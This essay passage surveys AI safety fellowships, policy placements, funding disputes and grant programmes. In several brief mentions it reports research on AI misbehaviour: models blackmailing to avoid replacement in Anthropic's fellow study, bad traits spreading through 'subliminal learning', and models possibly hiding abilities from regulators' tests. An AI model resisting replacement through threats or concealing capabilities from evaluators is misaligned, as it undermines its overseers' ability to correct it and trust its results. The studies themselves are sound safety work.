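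The fellows still come from varied backgrounds. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a technical governance researcher with degrees in computer science and economics who used to work at the Federal Reserve, and a former theatre producer who put on plays for the British army about AI in war. ERA probably lost some breadth by dropping the other risks, but fellows who all work on AI are more likely to be useful to each other within ten weeks.

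### PIBBSS and borrowed methods

PIBBSS is based on the idea that brains, ant colonies and societies are intelligent systems too, so the people who study them may notice things about AI that computer scientists miss. One 2023 fellow, Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, tested whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single model lacks. Another fellow learned during the three-month programme that the methods of computational neuroscience don't transfer directly to artificial networks, and that some may not transfer at all.

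In 2024 the programme moved to a London office shared with other AI safety researchers. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* highlights Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research. He studied a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into separate "features", which researchers hope to interpret one by one. He found that features tend to occur together in ways the usual assumptions don't allow for. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, extended part of a theory of how models learn and may later supervise doctoral students in AI safety. Six of eight mentors rated their projects' outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher.

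The new office brought fellows closer to the AI safety community, and more of them worked on present-day machine learning. But the organisers wanted a closer-knit cohort and a better balance of research directions the next year. They had cut the closing retreat to save money, which may explain why the cohort was less close than they wanted. The imbalance in research directions looks like a natural result of seating outsiders among insiders, who have interesting questions of their own and know which ones will impress an employer.

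In 2023, the organisers had more success with neuroscientists, evolutionary theorists and people who study dynamical systems than with social scientists, so Weil's law paper was unusual. They still think the social sciences have lessons to offer. PIBBSS's latest cohort, of about 20 people, runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, and the call for it listed political theory, media studies and the humanities among the relevant fields.

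### The Future of Life Institute and the long fellowship

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has supported researchers for much longer. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* give a student five years of tuition, $40,000 a year to live on and $10,000 for research expenses. Its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* pay $80,000 a year. Fellows stay at their own universities and meet at events.

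The doctoral fellowships give students time and a degree that any employer recognises, but fellows share an office with their department rather than with each other. Some have collaborated anyway. Stephen Casper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cynthia Chen at ETH Zurich and Usman Anwar at Cambridge, all fellows from the class of 2022, worked together on a paper about the limits of training AI on human feedback. They came from different universities but, as far as one can tell, the same discipline. The institute also had doctoral fellowships in US–China AI governance, a subject that needs people who understand two political systems as well as the technology. These could have given the technical students some policy colleagues, though people who meet only at occasional events will find it hard to write together.

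The fellowships come with an unusual condition on conflicts of interest. Fellows must acknowledge that the institute considers it "a net negative for humanity" to move from the fellowship to a company that is racing to build human-level AI and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. Fellows also agree that if they join one within two years of finishing, even on a safety team, they will donate half of their gross pay, including stock and bonuses, to charity.

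The condition addresses a plausible worry that researchers who hope for a job at a company will avoid embarrassing it. It doesn't stop fellows from collaborating with company staff. But it may put off good students who haven't yet decided where they want to work, and it keeps fellows away from some of the people best placed to observe new models.

The Future of Life Institute accepted no fellowship applications in autumn 2026, for the governance strand or any other. Its *Fellowships* describes this as a pause to reassess the programme's direction and doesn't say when applications will resume.

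### A cohort of philosophers

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, tried a cohort made up entirely of philosophers. It argued that AI safety was a young field, confused about its basic concepts, and that philosophers are good at working with unclear concepts. The speakers in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* included philosophers such as Peter Railton and Lara Buchak, and machine learning researchers such as Jacob Steinhardt and Rohin Shah.

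A dozen philosophers spent seven months on the programme and wrote 21 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety (2023). Elliott Thornley proved theorems about why it is hard to design an agent that lets people switch it off. Simon Goldstein worked on a survey of how AI systems deceive people with staff at the centre and Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow of the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes, so at most about $119,000 per philosopher went to the fellowship.

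The fellows all came from philosophy, which helped them establish AI safety as a topic in that field. They started three workshops at philosophy conferences and a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, which received over 30 submissions. Other philosophers could then write about AI safety and get credit for it in their own departments, which a mixed cohort would have struggled to arrange. It is harder to find out whether the fellowship changed what engineers did. Fellows received $50,000 for a workshop with technical researchers, but the number of papers mostly measures how productive the philosophers were.

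The Center for AI Safety followed this with a fellowship for economists, lawyers and international relations scholars in summer 2026. It lasted about three months rather than seven, and the centre asked for usable results by the end. That schedule suits an economist who already has a model to adapt, but it is tight for anyone who first has to learn how AI systems work.

### Fellowships inside AI companies

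More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. Each fellow works with a company mentor for four months and gets about $15,000 a month of computing. Over 65% have published work from their time there, and more than 35% later joined Anthropic full time. One group discovered "subliminal learning". They had a model with a preference for owls generate strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Bad behaviour can spread the same way, even after careful filtering of the data.

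The advantage of Anthropic's fellowship is its mentors, now that MATS offers technical fellows as large a computing budget. The mentors know which problems come up when a company trains and releases a large model. They also propose the projects, so fellows choose and shape their work from a list that follows Anthropic's research priorities. A fellow is therefore unlikely to spend four months on whether Anthropic should build such models at all, or on what a regulator should forbid it to do.

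This influence has limits. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 leading models from several companies in fictional offices and found that models from across these companies would resort to blackmail and other harmful acts when they faced replacement. A company that wanted only flattering research would not have pitched that project. The program's narrowness is clearer in its choice of participants. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate or machine learning experience, but the backgrounds it mentions are physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and other quantitative fields.

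In April, OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Its priority areas include ethics, privacy and the oversight of AI agents, and fellows get a stipend, computing resources and mentors from the company. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. Visiting fellows could supplement permanent teams, but they would be a poor replacement because they leave after five months and have little say over what the company releases.

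### Why careers between disciplines are hard to sustain

A fellowship may persuade someone to work between two fields without making it any easier to stay there. The best evidence on this comes from biomedicine, where Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, followed 154,021 people who received doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They measured how interdisciplinary a paper was by its references:

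interdisciplinarity = references outside the paper's main discipline ÷ all references

They gave each researcher a starting score equal to the median score of the papers from around the time of their dissertation, and considered a publishing career over after five years without a paper.

Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing by year 8, while it took more than 20 years for half of those in the broad middle to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped sooner than the middle, so moderately interdisciplinary researchers seem to have the longest careers. The quality of the work doesn't seem to be the reason, since papers with more outside references were less likely to end up with 11 citations or fewer. Berkes and colleagues suspect hiring and promotion, because departments mostly judge people by the standards of one discipline and researchers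 who have done a postdoc come up for tenure at about year 8.

Researchers who started out interdisciplinary also became less so, especially in the first few years, while those who started out in one discipline broadened. Students of interdisciplinary advisers tended to be more interdisciplinary themselves, so when an interdisciplinary researcher leaves, there may also be fewer successors. Berkes and colleagues warn against treating the adviser link as causal, because students choose their advisers. The career results need similar care, because someone who stops publishing may have gone to a company or a ministry. In biomedicine that looks like a loss to research, but it may be the outcome a funder concerned with existential risk wanted.

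A three-month fellowship would come at a bad time for Ruth, the machine learning postdoc interested in regulation. It would push her towards interdisciplinary work just as she enters the years in which people who do such work tend to stop publishing, and then the stipend would end. Five years of doctoral funding protects a student for longer, but it also ends before the tenure decision. It is safer to recruit people who are already established, as the philosophy fellowship did and PIBBSS increasingly does. These people come to interdisciplinary work late, but Berkes and colleagues find that researchers with a narrow start benefit only slightly less from it. Going from no references outside their field to only such references reduced their chance of writing a little-cited paper by about 11 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for other researchers.

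### Too many fellows?

The most common complaint about short fellowships is that they produce more junior researchers than organisations can employ or supervise. The roughly 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026 would exceed McAleese's estimate of the whole field, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). On 17 June 2026, the *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations, of which only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers. That figure excludes the large AI companies, and many jobs are never advertised publicly.

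Money wouldn't fix this quickly. People MATS interviewed said a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality drops, so organisations hire those who need almost no supervision. Suppose each supervisor can take on one new junior a year, and juniors need three years before they can supervise others. If nobody leaves, the number of supervisors eventually grows by about 47% a year, or 32% if juniors need five years. Even so, a field that starts with 300 supervisors has room for only 300 of this year's 2,000 fellows. AI may make the problem worse, since the interviewees expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

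Defenders of the programmes can point out that fellows find work. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 are in AI safety or security, though it is one of the most selective programmes and so a poor guide to the rest. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* accepts that supervisors are scarce and concludes that new programmes should aim at more senior people. It also recommends training research managers, who keep other people's projects on track and don't need to be brilliant researchers. Kairos and Constellation object to the emphasis on research. In their view, ambitious young people choose research fellowships because these are the recognised way into the field, even when they would be better at running things.

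Employers disagree about how long fellowships should be. Some told MATS that three months is too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce little research. The short trial seems worse for someone changing disciplines, because they would spend most of the four weeks learning the new field's vocabulary.

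The complaint also has less force for fellows who already have a job. A law professor who spends a summer on AI risk can go back to his job at a law school, so he isn't competing for any of the 69 roles. He may even become a supervisor there. A postdoc from the same cohort has no such post and may well be applying for one of the four.

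## Fellowships that place technical experts in policy work

In a placement fellowship, which usually lasts about a year, the host decides what the expert does. If a senator needs a memo on data centres within days, the fellow in the senator's office writes it. Research fellows have far more freedom. For example, participants in GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, a Washington programme for people who want to work on AI policy, carry out a research project of their own choice.

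In return, the host gets knowledge that its own staff lack. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review of the largest of the newer programmes, the charity evaluator Founders Pledge reports that fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government. Pay is only part of the reason. Remco Zwetsloot, who founded Horizon, had earlier helped recruit staff for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. He recalls in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that technical people without policy experience seemed risky to hire, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI.

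A placement fellowship lowers that risk because the host can try out a fellow while another organisation pays her salary. If her colleagues like her work, they may offer her a job. If she goes elsewhere, they can still call her when they have questions about AI models.

### From application to office

Ruth, the machine learning postdoc who suspects that models can hide abilities from a regulator's tests, would be a plausible candidate for Horizon's 2027 fellowship. According to the call reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026), she would have had to apply by 30 August 2026, answer written questions, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test. Horizon would also have checked her references. Most offers were due by the end of November. Her doctorate qualifies her for the middle of three levels, which pays $130,000 a year plus $17,000 in place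 of benefits.

Someone with a university job who joined the Horizon fellowship would train remotely and part time from January to March, so she could keep that job. The course covers how the federal government works and how to write a memo, and it ends with a weekend in Washington with dozens of people who work on technology policy. In April and May she would choose which offices to approach. Horizon would introduce her and help her prepare for interviews, but the offices would decide whom to take. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place. She would start work in the summer for a year, which both sides might extend. Horizon would pay her, and the host office would direct her work.

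This kind of fellowship is safer for Ruth than a three-month research fellowship because she needn't leave her postdoc until she has another position. But she gives up her research question, and her host may have no interest in hidden abilities.

*How My Congressional Fellowship Informed My Research Agenda* (Tama, 2025) describes a political scientist's eight months in 2012 with Representative Jim McGovern, a Democrat. Tama spent much of that time on the Magnitsky Act, a bill to impose sanctions on Russian officials who had committed gross human rights violations. He helped write to other members' offices asking them to sign on, and by August the bill had 39 cosponsors from each party. It also needed the support of the Republican chair of the foreign affairs committee, who had clashed with McGovern for years over Cuba. She backed it, and the House passed it by 365 votes to 43 after Tama had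 left.

A technical expert in a congressional office spends much of her time on ordinary staff work, very little of which requires a doctorate. Her special knowledge may matter on only a few days a year, but those days could be important, for example if a company's lobbyist tells the office that no test could detect what a bill asks developers to look for.

### The older programmes

Policy fellowships for political scientists long predate those focused on AI. According to its *History of the Congressional Fellowship Program*, the American Political Science Association sent its first fellows to Congress in 1953, when the public and the press knew little about how Congress worked. It hoped that scholars and journalists would write about Congress better after they returned home.

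In 1973 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed seven scientists and engineers in congressional offices to help legislators with increasingly technical questions. According to Pennisi's *Science Fellows Lend Expertise While Learning Politics*, one of them was Jessica Tuchman Mathews, a young biochemist who wanted to see what she was missing. She stayed in Washington and helped to found the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. Zwart writes that the first congressional fellow from the American Geophysical Union, a partner society, had two weeks of intensive training and then dozens of interviews with congressional staff to find a post. Horizon's fellows follow much the same steps, with a longer training course.

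AAAS has more than 4,600 former fellows, but its classes have shrunk, from 281 fellows in 2024–25 (AAAS's *Program History*) to 148 in 2025–26 (AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release*, 2026). Class sizes move a little early in each year while fellows wait for security clearances, but that can hardly explain a fall of nearly half. Most of the 148 went to the executive branch, and 38 went to Congress. In 2008, according to the National Academies' *Perceptions of the Peace and Security Community*, host agencies paid for their own fellows, while scientific societies paid for those in Congress. If that is still roughly how it works, the federal cuts of 2025 are the most likely cause of the decline. AAAS has meanwhile recruited six AI specialists for Congress and placed six scientists outside the federal government, in a pilot open to companies, think tanks and non-profits.

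AAAS reports that 88% of alumni gained lasting professional connections, but the figure doesn't show whether those connections are with people in policy, such as committee staff, or with other scientists.

The Scoville Peace Fellowship recruits people earlier in their careers, placing recent graduates in Washington think tanks and advocacy groups that work on peace and security, including the Arms Control Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Philipp Bleek, a fellow in 1999, told the Scoville Fellowship that it led him to work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that he would otherwise probably be working in environmental policy or trade. Former fellows rarely say so plainly what they would have done otherwise, although the programme naturally publishes accounts from its more satisfied alumni. Conflicts of interest are less of a problem for Scoville than for a congressional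 programme, because a fellow at an advocacy group works openly for a cause.

### Horizon and the programmes around it

Horizon began in 2022 as a trial that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) incubated and supported with almost $3 million. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows, and it planned to add 35 that year, its largest cohort, according to the job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Hosts have included the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

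"Technical expert" describes these fellows only loosely. Horizon accepts historians and lawyers who know a technology well. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* features Charlie Mlcek, an economics graduate who was the first to win the congressional fellowship straight from college and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Under the 2027 rules, junior fellows can work only at think tanks.

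Fellows have also done work some way from existential risk because their hosts needed it. One of the first fellows helped the health department run its free COVID test and mask programme. This is useful work, and it may teach a biologist more about responding to a pandemic than writing another paper would, but it might disappoint a donor interested only in the worst catastrophes.

Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. When Founders Pledge reviewed it, with just over 50 fellows placed, the figure was 100%. Part of this must be selection. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he looked for people willing to live on public-sector salaries in the long run, and that he kept the pay low enough not to attract anyone else. People chosen for wanting a policy career will tend to have one. (The pay has since gone up, from $105,000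 to $130,000 for most fellows, and a new senior level starts at $190,000, so he may now be recruiting a slightly different group.)

The fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This comes closer to showing a counterfactual effect, but Founders Pledge interviewed only a handful of fellows, and it was deciding whether to recommend Horizon to donors. It thought it was too early to be confident about the fellows' careers.

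The Horizon Institute for Public Service has added faster and shorter programmes. In summer 2026 it recruited experienced people for executive branch offices that urgently needed help with AI security, according to Opportunity Desk. It also ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Many participants in earlier workshops went on to one of the two organisations' fellowships, according to Horizon's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

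TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. *Where They're Serving*, its introduction to its sixteenth cohort, lists 15 fellows. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee, where she is improving how staff track its proceedings. Nine have AI in their brief, usually alongside another topic such as energy, privacy or the future of work. None of the descriptions mentions catastrophic risk, so a fellow who worries about it will have to raise it in an office that asked for help with other topics, such as data centres.

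In Europe, the Talos Network combines training in AI governance with time in Brussels and placements, mostly at think tanks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's policy fellowship, which drew thousands of applications, is closer to a research fellowship, since its fellows spend about three months on policy projects with a mentor. Both programmes have more freedom to focus on severe risks because they work through think tanks. But their fellows have to persuade officials from outside, while TechCongress fellows work in the same office as the decision-maker.

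### An evaluation of 250 residencies

The National Research Council's *Assessing the United States Institute of Peace Jennings Randolph Senior Fellowship* (2008) is the most careful study of a related, older fellowship. From 1987, the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, brought scholars, diplomats, journalists and others to Washington for ten months to study conflict and peace. Fellows did their own research in residencies close to government rather than taking placements inside it. The institute paid for the study, its first formal evaluation, after two decades and about 250 residencies.

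The National Academies' *Overview* explains that the best test of the programme would be to award fellowships at random among applicants good enough to win one, then compare the later work of those who received a fellowship and those who didn't. This wasn't possible, so the committee asked people what they thought of the programme. Of 246 former fellows, 24 had died, and the institute had lost touch with many of the others. Staff from the institute and the committee found working email addresses for 184, and 116 replied.

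The committee could contact the holders of only 25 of the 50 fellowships from the first five years, compared with 54 of the 55 from the last five. Deaths explain some of that gap, but people who have left a field are probably also harder to find than people who have stayed, and they may think less of the fellowship. The survey is therefore weakest on the early fellows, who could say the most about long-term effects.

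In the National Academies' *Views of Former Fellows*, two-thirds of the fellows who replied rated the programme "excellent", and nearly all the rest gave it the next-highest rating. Most found it useful for meeting colleagues. Over 40% had informally advised government agencies, but few had testified to Congress (11% of fellows up to 2001 and 7% after that). Two said they had persuaded policymakers to act on conflicts in Europe. Fellows were less satisfied with mentoring and with the chance to collaborate inside the institute, and one complained that some other fellows were rarely in their offices.

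The committee also sent a survey to 235 outside experts, of whom 65 replied. The respondents valued the programme more for bringing people together and informing policymakers than for cutting-edge research. The sample wasn't random, so it's hard to give their answers much weight. The evaluation also gives two different figures for the share of respondents who rated the fellowship's prestige at 4 or 5 out of 5, 43% in its summary and 61% in the chapter on the survey.

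The committee urged the institute to interview fellows when they leave, collect their CVs and build an alumni network. Horizon and TechCongress can do this with little effort while their alumni are few and easy to reach. They could also keep in touch with applicants they narrowly rejected, as a comparison group.

### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was then leading work on AI legislation, and each of his three main allies on it had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just helped unveil a plan for licensing AI, also had one, who had come directly from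 OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

Critics quoted in Politico saw a conflict of interest. They also feared that the network would draw Congress towards AI's long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now. On this view, there is a problem even if fellows do nothing improper, because a committee with three AI advisers may get one of them from a donor with strong opinions about which risks matter most.

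Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in how it screened, trained or placed fellows, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. He said Horizon's staff had worked as consultants to the foundation until they could set up their own legal entity. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the relationship had been hands-off from the beginning. He said Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and hosts set the agenda, and turns down donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. He also pointed to other funders.

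Two years later, the argument had moved to export controls on AI chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that Republican Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill to put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress". Horizon said that it doesn't screen for ideology and that hosts entirely direct the fellows' work. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that some fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

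Stretton's description doesn't fit the chip bill very well, since chipmakers lose sales when governments restrict exports. The worry about a single donor is more serious, and the reply about other funders only partly answers it. Coefficient Giving's main backer, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, compared with the $2.66 million Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent organisation. Even if the gift was meant to last several years, an organisation with one donor of that size has a strong reason to avoid displeasing it, whatever its fundraising policy.

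Horizon's best defence is that host offices choose their own fellows. A senator who already wants tighter chip controls has good reason to pick a fellow who knows about chips, and may have introduced the same bill without her. A list of fellows and bills doesn't show whether the senator's interest came before the fellow. But most Horizon fellows turn down at least one offer, so dozens of offices must have wanted a fellow and not got one. If their members later sponsored similar bills about as often as members who had fellows, the fellows probably made little difference to the legislation. Horizon has most of the records needed for this comparison, but nobody seems to have published one.

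### Disclosure and ethics rules

Both Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner trace the legality of these posts to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay people who work temporarily in government. The Act explains the fellows in federal agencies, but it can't fully explain those in Congress, where political scientists were already serving as fellows in 1953. The House and the Senate each have their own rules.

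Fellows in agencies face stricter conflict-of-interest rules than fellows in Congress. Criminal law bars outsiders assigned to an agency, much as it bars regular staff, from working on matters that would affect their own finances or their employer's. That law doesn't cover congressional staff. The Senate instead requires people who work there full time for months on outside pay to accept its code of conduct in writing, and the House expects a fellowship mainly to educate the fellow and not to benefit the sponsor.

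None of this fully answers the critics' objection in Politico's report, which is that the donor behind Horizon cares how the policy turns out. Horizon sells neither chips nor models, so it doesn't profit when a fellow helps draft an export control, and conflict-of-interest law doesn't treat a sincere belief as a financial interest. Disclosure suits this problem better than keeping the fellow away from the subject, which would remove the one person in the office who understands it. If every memo on AI came with a note of who paid its author, the senator could decide how much to discount the advice.

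The government could also pay for experts itself. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships aren't a long-term solution and that agencies need this knowledge permanently in-house. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced a US Tech Force of about 1,000 people serving one or two years (Euronews, 2025), which would be far larger than Horizon's 35. But the plan also lets experienced staff take leave from private companies to train and mentor the recruits. People who expect to return to a technology company have a more ordinary conflict of interest than Horizon's fellows do.

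### Does policy work change the research?

Tama's time in Congress changed what he studied. The number of members from both parties who backed the Magnitsky Act struck him, and he went on to research when foreign policy still wins bipartisan support. The Obama administration's opposition to the bill led him to a second project, on how Congress forces presidents to act on sanctions. His contacts also made it easier to get interviews. The American Political Science Association had hoped for this kind of result in 1953. But Tama already studied Congress, so working there was likely to give him research ideas.

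There is much less evidence of effects on technical research, perhaps partly because the newer programmes count staying in policy as success. Horizon is proud that over 90% of its alumni do so. But a machine learning researcher who stays in policy can't bring a regulator's problems back to her laboratory. Mathews, for example, took her training in biochemistry to Washington and never returned to laboratory research. If Ruth went back to research after a year in an agency, Horizon's measure would count her among the few who left policy, but she would know how little time a regulator's staff have to read test results and might design her tests accordingly.

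Policy can also influence researchers who have never worked in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes a cohort of fellows whose projects include better ways to evaluate advanced AI models before the government uses them. If federal buyers adopted these methods as a standard, developers would need tests that meet it, and researchers outside Washington would have a reason to invent them.

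## Grants: open calls, joint projects and delegated giving

Researchers who don't want to leave their laboratories may still take up a new problem if someone funds the work. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then about a year old and run by volunteers, made AI safety's first such offer to mainstream academics through an open call, a public request for proposals judged by reviewers. We know a lot about this call because Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped fund it and published its opinion of the results, both good and bad.

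### Elon Musk's gift

In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind. Elon Musk was impressed that so many of them agreed and gave the institute $10 million for a research programme.

The first call offered $6 million of this. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, and in July the institute chose 37 projects to share about $7 million, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists some of the winners. In three projects, AI systems would learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Michael Webb at Stanford would study how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial, and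 Heather Roff would study how people could keep meaningful control of AI-driven weapons. Oxford and Cambridge would set up a joint centre for AI policy.

The list of recipients probably raised the subject's standing. Tom Dietterich, the president of the main American society for AI research, won a grant for systems that notice when they face situations their designers did not anticipate. Manuela Veloso, one of his predecessors, and Francesca Rossi, who led the field's main international conference body, also won grants. A doctoral student who wanted to work on safety in 2015 could point a skeptical supervisor to these names.

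The projects covered computing, law, economics and policy, but most of those Kumar describes fit within one discipline. For example, Webb didn't need a roboticist, and Veloso didn't need an economist to work on making machines explain their decisions.

Musk required the institute to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Each good one-year project the panel chose used up first-year money and left a gap in spending in the second and third years that the panel could hardly fill. Open Philanthropy eased the problem with its own contribution. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, also suggested that applicants spread their budgets over a longer period, and many agreed.

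Other terms also discouraged applicants. Universities add a charge for buildings and administration to research grants, and large American universities often charge more than 50% on federal grants. The institute allowed only 15%, and some applicants didn't know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities. The institute also told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance. Some applicants from leading institutions then withdrew strong proposals between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that applying had come to seem like too much work for the money on offer, though it never got to ask the people who withdrew. It thought this might also explain why the winning proposals included so little work on deep learning, which was then transforming the rest of AI.

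### Forty-three papers and some doubts

After a year and a half, the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). The papers amount to slightly more than one per project, which seems respectable for work that had just begun. The workshop figure is harder to interpret because it includes workshops that grantees only attended. Neither number measures whether grantees in different fields, such as law and computer science, used each other's results.

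Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the call and later joined Open Philanthropy, sorted many of the projects into groups:

- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably wouldn't have happened without the call.
- Six concerned policy and strategy. At least some of these would probably have happened anyway, and Open Philanthropy doubted that it would have wanted to fund them directly.
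- Eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, who might well have done similar work without the money.
- Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to its summer programme.

These groups total 29 of the 37 projects and may overlap, so at least eight projects received no such verdict. Dewey had little confidence in his judgments because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. He also mostly avoided naming them, to protect their reputations, so outsiders can't check his judgments.

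The low opinion of the policy projects is awkward for a call that set out to involve several disciplines. But it rests on a brief look by a funder whose advisers on the call were technical people. Policy scholars often need little more than time to write, so they might plausibly also have gone ahead without a grant. A funder can respond by leaving policy out, or by paying for things policy scholars can't easily do on their own, such as working with an engineer for a year.

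Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about relabelling. A researcher who already works on, say, how robots cope with unfamiliar objects can add a paragraph about safety to a proposal, win the grant and carry on as before. This can improve the field's standing, since a respected professor who calls her work "AI safety" makes the phrase easier for others to use. But it produces no new research, and it inflates any count of people who have entered the field.

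In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the extra projects would have won money from the call without its grant. In its review two years later, it identified about eight projects that had fallen below the funding cutoff before its grant, but thought the panel might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. Judging by the grantees' own first-year reports, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two were behind. If projects near the bottom of the list did that well, the call could probably have put more money to good use. Lempel thought the grant had been worth its cost, but was less sure that it had been worth his time.

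Some of the larger effects may have been indirect. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, contacted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure that the institute's call had contributed to this. Public agencies have far bigger budgets than the institute, so even a small change in what they ask for could have more effect than all 37 grants.

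### Ninety minutes in a room

A funder could best test whether grants create collaborations by deciding at random who meets whom and then tracking who works together. Nobody seems to have done this for existential risk, but researchers at Harvard Medical School have done it for medical imaging.

In late 2011 the school offered up to 15 grants of $50,000 for new uses of advanced scanning technology. Good proposals needed both imagers, who understand the scanners, and clinicians, who understand the diseases. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues built an experiment into the application process, which they describe in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. At least one person on each application had to attend one of three evening events. The experimenters randomly assigned the 402 participants to one of four rooms on their night. In each room, half the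 people stood beside posters of their ideas for 45 minutes while the others came round to talk to them, and then they swapped. Afterwards everybody received a booklet of all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms had much the same written information and differed mainly in whom they had met.

Among pairs who attended on the same night, 0.28% of those who shared a room later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms. That is an increase of 75%, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%. This interval may be too optimistic, because the simplest version of the analysis is significant only at the 10% level, which would normally mean that a 95% interval includes zero.

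Nineteen pairs who had shared a room applied together, compared with about 11 if they had applied at the same rate as pairs from different rooms. The evenings therefore produced roughly eight extra partnerships, or less than one for each of the 12 rooms. These partnerships took little extra effort because people had to attend the event anyway, but eight would be a disappointing result for a conference held mainly to create them.

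The extra partnerships were also mostly between people in the same clinical area, such as cancer or neurology, who made up 11 of the 19 pairs. Sharing a room had an estimated effect of zero on pairs from different areas. Imagers and clinicians, whom the programme most wanted to introduce to each other, gained no more from sharing a room than other pairs did.

"Clinical area" here describes the medical problem in a person's proposal, not their training, so an imager and an oncologist who both wanted to study tumours would count as sharing an area. The result may mean that strangers work together when they already share a problem, whatever their disciplines. With only 19 pairs, it is hard to say more than that. For existential risk, it would suggest inviting, for example, biologists and lawyers who already care about mirror bacteria, rather than assorted experts who might find a shared problem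 once they meet.

Most applicants seem to have relied on people they already knew. Every application had to include at least two investigators, but two-thirds of the 224 applications included only one person who had attended the events, so those attendees had found their partners elsewhere. Having already written a paper together was by far the best predictor of applying together, with an association roughly a hundred times as large as the effect of sharing a room. A call that requires mixed teams may therefore mostly fund ones that already exist. Funding them can still be worthwhile, since they need money too, but the funder shouldn't claim to have created their ties.

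### Six years later

Scientists who apply jointly for a grant promise to work together, but many never do. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) checked what the same scientists had published from 2013 to 2018. They looked at 15,817 pairs among the 306 participants whose electronic badges had recorded whom they talked to face to face.

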